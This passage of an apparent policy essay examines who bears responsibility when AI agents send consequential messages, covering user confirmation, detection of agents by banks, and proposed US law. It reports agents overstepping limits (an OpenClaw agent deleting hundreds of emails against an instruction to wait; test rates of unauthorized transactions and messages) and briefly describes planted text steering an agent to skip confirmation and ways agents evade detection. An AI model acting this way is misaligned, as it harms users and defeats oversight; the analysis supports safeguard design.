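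These protections can make disputes harder to resolve. Dana might need to prove months later which session sent her resignation, and by then a short-lived reference could have disappeared from the logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists when an identifier should link to information about the user as a question for further research. As a compromise, her login provider could keep the link and release it only in a dispute. But the provider might then hold a list of every institution her assistant had contacted, including the company that had offered her the job.

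## The view that a person should confirm consequential messages

A delegation record sets an agent's limits before the agent starts work. Confirmation happens later, when a particular message is ready and a person must approve it before it takes effect. If somebody had asked Dana on the first afternoon whether she wanted to resign, she could have said she hadn't decided, and her employer would have kept her post open.

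Confirmation from Dana herself would also settle most of the legal argument, because the act would be hers, she would have meant it, and the recipient would have good reason to rely on it. But the request for confirmation has to reach Dana rather than her assistant, and she has to read it before she answers.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, so she knew more than most users about how agents fail. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to". The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer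 that hosted it and shut down its processes.

Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session reaches the limit, OpenClaw compresses the earlier part. She believed her instruction disappeared in the compression, but she wasn't certain, because she had also tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's settings files and thought she might have missed one.

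On either explanation, OpenClaw could delete email the whole time, and the only safeguard was an instruction in its working memory to wait. With an enforced check, software outside the model holds each deletion until the user approves it, so the model can't delete anything on its own even if it loses the instruction. OpenClaw later told Yue that it had saved a hard rule to get explicit approval first, but that rule, like Dana's instruction not to send, was only text that the model might fail to follow.

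### Which messages need a question

In its guidance for developers of Copilot plugins, Microsoft bases confirmation on the type of web request. Copilot normally offers users an "always allow" option for GET requests, which fetch data, but not for POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE requests, which can change it. Ordinary software can apply this rule without understanding the request. But the rule can't distinguish a resignation from a note about lunch, because an agent sends both with the same type of request. If Dana had to approve every email, nearly all her approvals would be for messages as minor as the note about lunch.

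A second language model could judge how risky each action is and interrupt the user only for the risky ones. She would see fewer prompts, but a polite email to her employer may not look risky, even though it is consequential because of what the employer will do with it.

A better trigger for confirmation would be a short list of effects: ending a job, paying a large sum, paying a new payee, or giving up a claim. The recipient can apply this list most reliably because it knows what action it is about to take.

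### Who should ask

If the agent is the one that asks the user to confirm a message, she depends on the same model whose mistakes the confirmation is supposed to catch. The agent may not realise that it has misread her. A stranger could also plant text instructing it not to ask, or to describe a $40,000 transfer as a routine update.

The assistant's maker can build the confirmation step into the surrounding software, which then blocks the message until the user approves it. This works for the routes that the software controls. If the agent can also operate a browser where the user is logged in to Gmail, it may be able to press Send there without the user's confirmation.

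A mail platform such as Gmail could hold messages from every connected assistant for the user to confirm. But the platform would have to read each email to judge whether it was consequential, and it would struggle to tell an agent's clicks in a browser from the user's.

A recipient can ask Dana to confirm a message no matter which software she uses, and doing so would also help it detect messages sent by a thief who had broken into her account. But criminals could imitate these requests. A text message reading "We have received your resignation, click here to cancel" would frighten many employees into clicking. An employer can reduce this risk by leaving links out of its requests and asking employees to call a number they already have.

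### A channel the agent cannot use

The employer can't confirm that Dana approved a message by sending a code to her mailbox, because her assistant can read the code and send it back. A correct reply shows only that whoever can send mail from the account can also read it. The assistant can also click through an "Are you sure?" page on the benefits agency's website.

A text message to Dana's phone is better only if the assistant can't read her texts. Some phones copy texts to the owner's computer, and some agents connect to messaging services. A fingerprint scan in the bank's phone app is stronger, because an agent might open the request but can't provide the fingerprint. A call to the number she gave when she was hired would also work in most cases, although software can now hold a phone conversation.

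The recipient also has to protect the contact details. If the personnel office accepts a new phone number by email, an agent or a thief with access to the mailbox could change the number and then send a resignation.

### The European rule on payments

European payment law already requires a confirmation of one specific act. As the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains, when a customer starts an electronic payment remotely, her payment company must use strong authentication that links the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee. Lawyers call this dynamic linking. The details are in Article 5 of a 2018 EU regulation, under the heading *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*:

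1. The company makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. Her authentication produces a code that is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The company accepts the code only if it matches the original amount and payee.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

For example, the customer's phone can compute the code from the amount, the payee and a secret key. If someone changes $40,000 to $45,000 after she approves the payment, the bank calculates a different code and the payment fails. It also fails if someone changes the payee.

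The code shows that the approval belongs to this payment, but it can't show that the customer read the details. EBA's *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, a question submitted to the authority, describes payment companies that text the amount, the payee and the code together so that the customer can check them. An agent that reads the customer's texts could copy the code without her seeing any of it.

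### What Dana would see

Employers and agencies could borrow the European rule by tying each approval to one act and its consequences. Dana's employer might text this to her phone:

> We received an email from your address today resigning from your job. We have not accepted it. If you want to resign, call the personnel office on the number on your staff card by 5 p.m. on Tuesday. Your last day would be Friday 18 December. If you do not want to resign, you do not need to do anything.

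Her bank could show this in its phone app:

> Pay $40,000 from your savings account to R. Mercer, account ending 0926? You have not paid this person before, and we may be unable to get the money back. Use your fingerprint to pay R. Mercer $40,000, or press Refuse.

The benefits agency could text:

> Someone using your login asked us today to withdraw your benefits appeal. Your appeal is still open. If you withdraw it, you cannot appeal again, because the time limit ends today. If you want to withdraw it, call the number on our last letter to you. If you want to keep your appeal, you do not need to do anything.

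In all three cases, if Dana doesn't reply, her job, money or appeal stays as it was. An employee who does want to resign shouldn't lose time while the employer confirms, so the employer could count her notice from the day the email arrived. A claimant filing an appeal needs the opposite default. The agency should accept the filing at once and confirm it later, or she could miss the deadline while waiting for a text.

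The approval should cover only the act described. If the assistant sends a second email that moves Dana's last day to this afternoon, the personnel office has to ask again.

### What assistants do by default

At first, Claude asked before sending Gmail messages unless the user changed the setting, according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*. Anthropic later announced, in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action, lets safe ones proceed and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* now says that Claude asks for approval before each email only "outside Auto mode", an exception missing from an earlier version of the page. In Auto mode, Claude can send email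 without asking unless the check flags the message or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. A user who wants to approve each email can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the tool to "Always ask".

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says that Auto is the default mode in the newer version of the browser extension's side panel. It advises users to stay close or consider Manual mode when the work involves money or "messages sent as you". Anthropic prohibits Claude from making financial transactions through the extension in any mode.

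Under ChatGPT's fallback setting, "Allow low-risk actions", ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or may fail, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. OpenAI cites sending an email as an example of an action that may need extra review, so a user can't be sure in advance that she will see a prompt. The prompt shows the app and the proposed action, and on some personal accounts it includes an "Always allow" button. For agents that businesses build in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes human approval as the default for actions that change data, but an agent's author can change this.

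Google doesn't promise that its agents will always ask for confirmation. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes an agent "designed to ask" before it sends communications, makes purchases or submits web forms, but adds that its safeguards don't guarantee protection. If a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, she may be unable to stop an unintended action. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini may hand the last step of a financial transaction back to the user. *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that Gemini might place an order without the user's confirmation.

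These companies tend to be strictest about money. Some of their products would have made it harder for Dana's assistant to send the $40,000 than to send her resignation, even though the law already protects a bank customer more than an employee or a claimant.

### How often agents ask

OpenAI has published the most detailed measurements. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported that the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, though OpenAI thought flaws in the test made this figure too low. The rate was 99.9% for high-stakes communications and 100% for financial transactions. At 99.9%, the agent still sends one high-stakes message in a thousand without asking, and it has to recognise that a message matters before it can ask.

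OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. OpenAI ran them with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions for when the model should stop and get approval. The table shows how often two of the models did something unauthorized.

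| Unauthorized outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Because OpenAI made the tasks difficult on purpose, these percentages don't estimate ordinary failure rates. In these tests, the policy prevented most of the older model's unauthorized transactions but only about a third of its unauthorized messages. The newer model's better training reduced unauthorized messages much more than the policy did. OpenAI trains its models to follow the policy but gives it to them as instructions, so it resembles Yue's request more than an enforced check.

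A user who hands over several jobs in one conversation, as Dana did, gives an agent more chances to apply the permission for one job to another. OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, on sequences of related tasks in which the agent's authority often changed without the user saying so. A moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into another, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the runs had severe consequences.

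An automated check has the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its coding agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. If the check on Gmail works the same way, it would probably stop an email that Dana had expressly told Claude not to send, but it might mistake a remark like "Let's get these out of the way today" for permission.

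### Whether people read what they approve

The main objection to confirmation is that people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But many users seem impatient with the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. In a post titled *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user who approves the same kind of update every time asked OpenAI for a way to stop the prompts.

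Anthropic also tested attention directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the check had missed, so adding human review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

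The testers also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the theory that repetition reduces attention, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it timed the dangerous prompt at random. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

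There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to Dana. The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose. A shell command is much harder to understand than "resign from your job". Anthropic sells the automated check and published the study to explain why it was making Auto mode the default. Even so, with a refusal rate of 13.6%, people would have to be several times more attentive to their own affairs for their approval to be strong evidence of what they wanted.

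Older research on computer warnings supports the same conclusion. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment with warnings about phone apps, participants heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

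### Fewer questions, from the recipient

Supporters of confirmation can accept all this evidence and reply that it counts only against frequent prompts about steps that rarely matter, such as the dozens a coding assistant shows each day. Dana's employer would ask her to confirm a resignation perhaps once in several years, in plain words, through a channel her assistant doesn't use.

Some evidence supports this reply. Claude Code's users approve almost every command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to judge. The comparison with consequential messages is imperfect, because a user may reject a plan to improve it, whereas rejecting a resignation message would mean that she never wanted to resign.

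Browser warnings also show that people don't ignore everything. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings in two browsers. Users clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked past fewer than 25% of malware and phishing warnings in each browser. Wording and layout may explain part of the gap between the browsers, but Firefox could also remember a user's decision, which spared users some repeat warnings.

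The reply is strongest for resignations and withdrawn appeals, which are rare, and weaker for payments. A person whose agent pays her bills might get several questions a week from her bank, and after a year of approving the electricity bill she might approve a payment to R. Mercer as well. The bank could ask only about new payees and unusual amounts, but it would then miss an agent that pays a familiar company twice. No single recipient controls the total number of questions, so if every shop, bank and agency adopts confirmation, the customer may get questions all day even though each one seldom asks.

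Reflexive approval also has a legal drawback, because if Dana approves a transfer without reading it, she has still authorized it. A confirmation that people don't read can therefore shift a loss from the institution to the customer without making the loss any less likely.

### Amazon and children's purchases

One American case limits how far a company can rely on a weak approval step. In November 2011, Amazon began letting apps charge customers for extras such as virtual coins. Many of the apps were children's games, and at first a child could buy the extras without the parent's password. Amazon later required the password for some purchases. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, entering it once often let the child keep buying for 15 minutes to an hour.

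In *FTC v. Amazon* (2016), a federal court in Seattle held that Amazon had acted unfairly by charging account holders without their express, informed consent. After both sides dropped their appeals in 2017, more than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds.

The court focused on the company that had designed the approval step, even though the parents had chosen the tablet, linked it to their own accounts and handed it to a child. On the strict view that account holders answer for whatever their accounts do, the parents should have paid. The password period resembles an "Always allow" button, since one approval covers later purchases that the account holder hasn't seen.

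The case helps Dana most against companies that take payments or supply assistants. Amazon kept a share of each sale and could have fixed its own payment screen, while her employer earns nothing from a resignation she didn't want. The FTC enforces the law behind the case, so Dana couldn't sue under it herself. Under that law, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A supplier that clearly explained its approval settings would argue that Dana could have avoided the injury by choosing Manual mode.

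### An experiment that would settle it

Anthropic's study tested frequent prompts from the assistant. Testing the reply would require a trial in which people use agents on their own accounts and the recipients, not the assistant, send the prompts. Researchers could recruit an employer, a bank and a public agency, and about 1,200 of their employees, customers and claimants, and run the trial for at least two months so that habits have time to form.

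The researchers would randomly give half the participants an assistant that asks before every action and the other half one that rarely asks. Within each half, they would randomly assign a third to get no question from the recipient, a third to get a general one ("Approve this request?"), and a third to get one like those drafted for Dana. At a random moment, the researchers would send one message that the participant had not asked for, such as a resignation, and the institution would record her answer without acting on the message. About 200 people in each of the six groups would usually be enough to detect a rise from 14% to 25% in the share of unwanted messages stopped.

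The researchers would also have to count the messages that people wanted to send but failed to confirm, because a system that stops every false resignation and half the real ones would be little use. Participants would need to agree beforehand to receive a false message at some point, and knowing this could make them more alert than usual.

The most informative group would be people who get constant prompts from their assistant and a rare, specific question from the recipient. If they stop most of the unwanted messages, frequent prompts from an assistant don't make a good question from someone else ineffective, and recipients have a strong reason to start asking. If they approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, the habit of approving carries over to the recipient's question, and better wording won't fix that.

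## Whether institutions can detect agents and may refuse them

An institution has to recognise AI agents before it can question or refuse them. If Dana's employer, bank and benefits agency could tell her assistant's messages from her own, they could fairly be expected to check the assistant's messages and could refuse them if they wished. Otherwise, they couldn't fulfil a duty to check agents' messages, and a ban would stop only the agents that are easy to spot.

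Detection matters more to an institution's right to refuse agents than to its duty to check messages. An employer can check every resignation by phoning the employee, without knowing who used an agent. But a bank that refused every online transfer to keep agents out would lose its online customers.

### Text

Detectors of AI-written text have improved since 2023. In January of that year, OpenAI released a detector that recognised only 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, a length many resignations don't reach, and withdrew it within six months. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, almost never missed AI text or flagged human text, even in passages of 50 words or fewer. It was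 also the only one to keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

An institution that bought a weaker detector could harm people who write their own messages. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. A benefits agency that held up messages flagged by a detector like that would delay many claimants who had written their own messages in plain English.

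Even a perfect detector would establish only that an AI wrote a message, not that the user hadn't approved it. A calculation with assumed numbers shows how little the detector's accuracy matters. Suppose that employers receive 10,000 resignation emails, that AI wrote 4,000 of them, and that employees had not approved 10 of those 4,000. The detector recognises 90% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

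| Assumed type of email | Number received | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 6,000 | 60 |
| AI wrote it and the employee approved it | 3,990 | 3,591 |
| AI wrote it and the employee had not approved it | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,660 |

Of the 3,660 flagged emails, 9 are unapproved, or about one in 407. A perfect detector would give 10 in 4,000, or one in 400. The improvement is tiny because nearly all the flagged emails come from people who wanted to resign and had help with the wording.

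The employers could still use the flags to decide whom to phone. They would make 3,660 calls instead of 10,000 and miss one of the ten unapproved resignations. That might be worthwhile for a large payroll company, but Dana's employer sees only a few resignations a year and would do better to phone everybody.

### Browser sessions

A bank or agency can observe much more in a browser session than an employer can in an email. It can see the internet address, the type of browser, the timing of keystrokes and the path of the pointer. When a program controls a browser through the standard automation interface, the browser also sets a flag that websites can read. These signs work well for detecting an agent that runs in a data centre and doesn't hide, but less well for one that uses the customer's own computer and browser. A developer can also remove or imitate some of them.

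Some of the better measurements of how well agents can be detected come from pointer movements. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2022) reports distinguishing human movements from realistic synthetic ones with an average accuracy of 93%, using a single movement. The synthetic movements came from purpose-built generators, not language-model agents, so accuracy could be higher or lower for Dana's assistant. An accuracy of 93% would also be too low for a bank to rely on alone. If human and synthetic movements were misclassified equally often, a bank with a million human logins a day would wrongly flag about 70,000 of them. Banks can combine many signals over a whole session, which should reduce the errors, but they rarely publish the results.

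Puzzles meant to check that a visitor is human now offer little protection. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved every image challenge they met in Google's widely used test. They also found that the test relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to judge whether a visitor was human. An agent in Dana's browser has her cookies and history, so such a test would tend to accept it as Dana.

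The Financial Data Exchange (FDX) sets standards for sharing financial data in North America. In an April brief, FDX (2026) describes customers pointing agents, for example ones on their own devices, at their bank's website "outside any existing framework". Programs have copied data from bank websites for years, a practice known as screen-scraping. In slides for a July webinar, FDX (2026) says that scraping scripts used to be harder to maintain and that many banks could block them. A script breaks when the bank moves a button, but an agent that reads the screen can look for where the button went.

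### Telephone calls

People are poor at recognising synthetic voices. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners recordings of real and cloned voices. The listeners identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, and judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. Unlike these listeners, a call-centre worker can ask questions and notice odd pauses, but she is busy, hears the voice over a phone line and has no reason to expect software.

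Detection software is less accurate outside the laboratory. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On audio, the detectors scored 48% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

A synthetic voice is also weak evidence that the customer didn't approve the call. Some people who have lost their speech use one for every call. A bank that hung up on all synthetic voices would stop these customers from banking by phone, and it would still have to decide whether to deal with an agent that a customer had asked to call.

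### The banks' dispute in October 2026

The largest public argument about refusing agents began on an earnings call. On 13 October, Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, argued that unrestricted access by outside agents would endanger the bank and its clients, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that JPMorgan would not let such agents move money or pay bills from customers' accounts.

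Within a week, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all took the position that outside AI agents may not move money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that Schwab was blocking Meta's agent, Muse, dozens of times a week. Authorized connections could still read balances, and Bank of America was working with companies that develop agents to write rules on liability.

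On 22 October Mills reported that major banks were finding unauthorized outside agents inside customers' accounts. Most of these customers had willingly given the agents their logins, which most banks' rules forbid. Bank executives called the situation horrifying. Several banks were rewriting their terms of service, and a Chase spokesperson repeated that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. But some executives told Mills that customers would want agents and that the industry would need a middle ground.

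David Sacks, a White House adviser, replied that the customers had shared their data willingly. That agrees with Mills's reporting on most of the cases, but it doesn't address the smaller group in which agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Someone who lets an agent read her balance hasn't agreed to every transfer it might make. Sacks's point could also count against customers later, because under Regulation E a customer who willingly shared her login may have to bear the loss.

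The banks' evidence covers only the agents they noticed. *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Richard Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, who told Reuters that he receives a daily report on blocked agents and that "it's not many". Wurster thought few people were using agents for their finances yet. He may be right, but a count of blocked agents can't show it. Suppose Schwab blocks 50 a week. It would be missing about 6 more if it recognises 90% of agents, and 450 more if it recognises 10%. The signs that identify a well-known product such as Muse may not identify a program that a customer runs on her own laptop.

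New terms of service may help institutions more than new detectors, at least in principle. A bank can close the account of a customer who breaks a rule against sharing logins, even if it learns about the agent only when she complains about a transfer. Under Regulation E, however, it can't use those terms to increase her liability for an unauthorized transfer. Regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents were unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*, 7 December 2026).

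Detecting an agent also doesn't tell a bank what the customer authorized, which is harder to establish. At a November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, panelists discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. If Dana's bank had known that her assistant was clicking, it still wouldn't have known about her instruction not to send.

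### The claim that people have a right to delegate

The opposing view is that an account belongs to the customer, who may choose any helper. Financial technology companies made this argument before agents became common. In an August 2025 letter to President Trump about the fees banks wanted to charge for access, published by the Financial Technology Association (2025), the industry claimed that "account access and data belong to the customer". Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, now applies the same reasoning to AI assistants and argues that consumer permission kept access open. Both the association and Plaid have a commercial interest in access. Their best legal support is a 2010 federal statute that entitles consumers to their account information, subject to CFPB rules, but a right to information does not include a right to have software move money.

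Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would create a broader right. His AI AGENT Act began as a discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which he released on 29 June. It concerns "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user expressly authorizes to deal with a large online platform for her in a way that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform counts as large if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The draft works as follows:

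1. The company that offers the agent registers with the FTC. A user who runs an agent for herself counts as a provider too, so she would also have to register.
2. The user designates the agent to manage her online interactions, purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user".
3. The platform maintains an interface through which the agent can do this. It may set security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use.
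4. The platform may refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or one whose user has withdrawn consent. If it refuses an agent on security grounds, it must report its reasons to the FTC, and the provider can appeal.

The agent would owe its user duties that no contract could waive. It would have to act with ordinary care, keep records of what it did, and show them to the user on request. It also could not manage her accounts in a way that was "inconsistent with the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", as Dana's assistant did three times in one afternoon.

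The draft would give her little direct help. It leaves enforcement to the FTC and, for that purpose, attributes violations to the provider only when they form a pattern. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill as Warner introduced it doesn't resolve when an agent legally binds its user or how to divide the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorization. The June draft assigns part of that problem to a group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and government from agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake".

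The bill would also cover only some of Dana's recipients. The draft's definition of an online provider includes personal finance services, and the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) extends the right to online banking. JPMorgan Chase is probably large enough to be covered, but a regional bank is not. Gmail would be covered as a communications service. Her employer is not an online platform, and the definition doesn't mention public agencies.

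The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced a proposal that would require agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorization. This proof of permission is the most useful part for recipients. NIST would identify or write standards for limited, revocable credentials, for checking an agent's registration, and for communicating a withdrawal of permission in real time. A bank that received such a credential wouldn't have to guess from pointer movements whether an agent was acting.

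This depends on agents using the interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and deals with the platform as if it were the user. Such an agent could keep working unregistered and unrecognised. The bill gives providers a reason to register their agents, since registered agents would get reliable access, but it gives platforms no new way to detect unregistered ones.

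Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the aim of Senator Warner's bill but doubts that the tools to carry it out exist. Her *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) compares the bill to the 1968 *Carterfone* decision, which made telephone monopolies let customers attach their own devices. She values agents that work for the user rather than the platform, because they could get past manipulative website designs and find better prices. But she notes that nobody can yet produce a reliable record of why an agent acted, and that even a willing provider may be unable to keep its agent acting in the user's interest. An agent's mistake about what its user wanted might also look like favouritism toward its provider. She thinks Congress could push the technology forward by demanding reliable records of why agents act. She worries more about leaving registration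 to an FTC that the President now controls more closely.

Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote. Unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Warner would have to reintroduce it.

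### Whether the user's permission is enough

Until Congress acts, Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity offers the closest thing to a legal answer on whether institutions may refuse agents. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Perplexity's browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that an assistant acting for a user has the same permission as the user.

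Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had collected its users' Facebook data with their consent, but the Ninth Circuit held that it broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The court reasoned that a bank could likewise turn away someone who arrived with a shotgun to open a friend's safe-deposit box, even if the friend had lent him the key.

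In March 2026 a district judge applied similar reasoning to Comet, finding that Perplexity probably had its users' permission but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling instead treated the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. On that reasoning, the visitor to a website is the customer using the assistant, not the company that makes it.

The ruling concerns only what counts as unlawful access under one statute, so it does not establish a right to delegate. Comet's assistant also ran on the user's own machine, and an agent that logs in from its provider's servers looks more like the situation in Power Ventures. A finding that the user did nothing unlawful would not require Amazon to serve her assistant. Amazon can still try to block it, and a bank can still enforce its terms against the customer.

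This reasoning could work against Dana. If the user is the one who accesses the account whenever her assistant clicks, her bank will argue that she also ordered the transfer. A court could separate the two questions, since permission to enter an account is not consent to a payment. But a lawyer who wins access for agents by arguing that they are merely the user's tools also strengthens the strict view that the user answers for everything the agents do.

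### The banks' best case and the customers'

The banks' best argument is that they can't see whether an agent is doing what its user wanted, and may have to refund the loss if it isn't. A bank can limit a connection it has vetted to reading balances or paying known companies, but it can't set those limits on software that uses the customer's full login. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that mandatory access could also give attackers more ways in.

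Some of the banks' reasons are commercial as well. Wurster told Reuters that Schwab blocks agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own cash-management tool, Smart Cash, and that Schwab is introducing a product called Charley. An independent agent might move a customer's idle savings to whichever bank paid the most interest. This commercial interest is a reason to let somebody other than the banks judge which refusals are necessary, though it doesn't make the security argument false.

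Customers who can't easily use a bank's website have the best argument for being allowed to use agents. A blind customer's screen reader may fail on a transfer page that an agent can handle. A person with limited use of her hands may need an hour to complete a benefits form. If the institution bans agents, these customers have to ask a relative or an employee for help and reveal their finances to that person. Detection systems may also mistake them for agents more often, because someone who navigates by keyboard and never moves the pointer can look like a program.

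US disability law gives some support to a disabled customer who wants her bank to accept an AI agent. The Americans with Disabilities Act lists banks among the businesses that must make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers, and public agencies have similar duties. Whether admitting an AI agent is a reasonable change is unsettled. A bank could answer that it already offers telephone service and trained staff. The customer could reply that these are slower, keep shorter hours and require her to discuss her affairs with a stranger.

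Banks already have to accept some human delegates they didn't choose. A customer can sign a power of attorney that lets another person manage her account, and New York law prohibits banks from refusing a valid statutory form without reasonable cause. However, the bank knows who that person is, and the customer can sue him if he empties the account. Warner's registration scheme would similarly put an identifiable company behind each agent, although the bill leaves open what that company would have to pay.

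For these reasons, a total ban on agents seems hard to justify if an institution offers no equally usable alternative. A duty to admit any program with the right password also seems hard to justify. Institutions could let agents in general read account information, but require a registered agent or the customer's confirmation, through a channel she can use, for transferring money or withdrawing a claim.

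### Tests that banks could run now

How far a bank should go depends on how accurately it can tell agents from people, which it could test without waiting for Congress. It could recruit volunteers, including people who use screen readers and synthetic voices, and mix their own sessions with sessions run by agents on a provider's servers, in the volunteer's browser and on the phone. Staff would then try to identify the agents without being told which sessions were theirs. The bank would publish how many agents it missed and how many people it wrongly flagged for each route. If it missed most of the agents in customers' own browsers, a ban would mainly penalize providers that were open about their software.

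The bank could also phone customers after it recognised an agent and ask whether they had wanted the action it took. If nearly all of them had, Sacks's reply would describe the situation well, and the banks would struggle to defend refusing agents in general. If one in twenty had not, the banks' fears would look reasonable, at least for transfers.

The effect of the bans is harder to measure, because some customers will stop using agents while others will switch to ones the bank can't recognise. A bank could open a limited official channel to a random half of the customers who wanted one, then compare the two halves after a year, counting unapproved transfers, hidden agents discovered later, and customers who could no longer manage their accounts alone.

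## Who can prevent the loss most cheaply, and what can be undone

Institutions often can't tell when an agent is acting, so some unwanted messages will get through even if every bank and employer bans agents. Supporters of the strict view and supporters of a duty to check disagree about who could have stopped those messages most easily. The first group says it was Dana, who could have chosen an assistant that can't send email, while the second says it was her employer, which could have telephoned her.

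Both sides rely on an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued for placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it at the least cost. That party then has a reason to take the precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent, and no others.

### What each party knows and can do

| Party | What it knows | What it can do | What limits it |
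|---|---|---|---|
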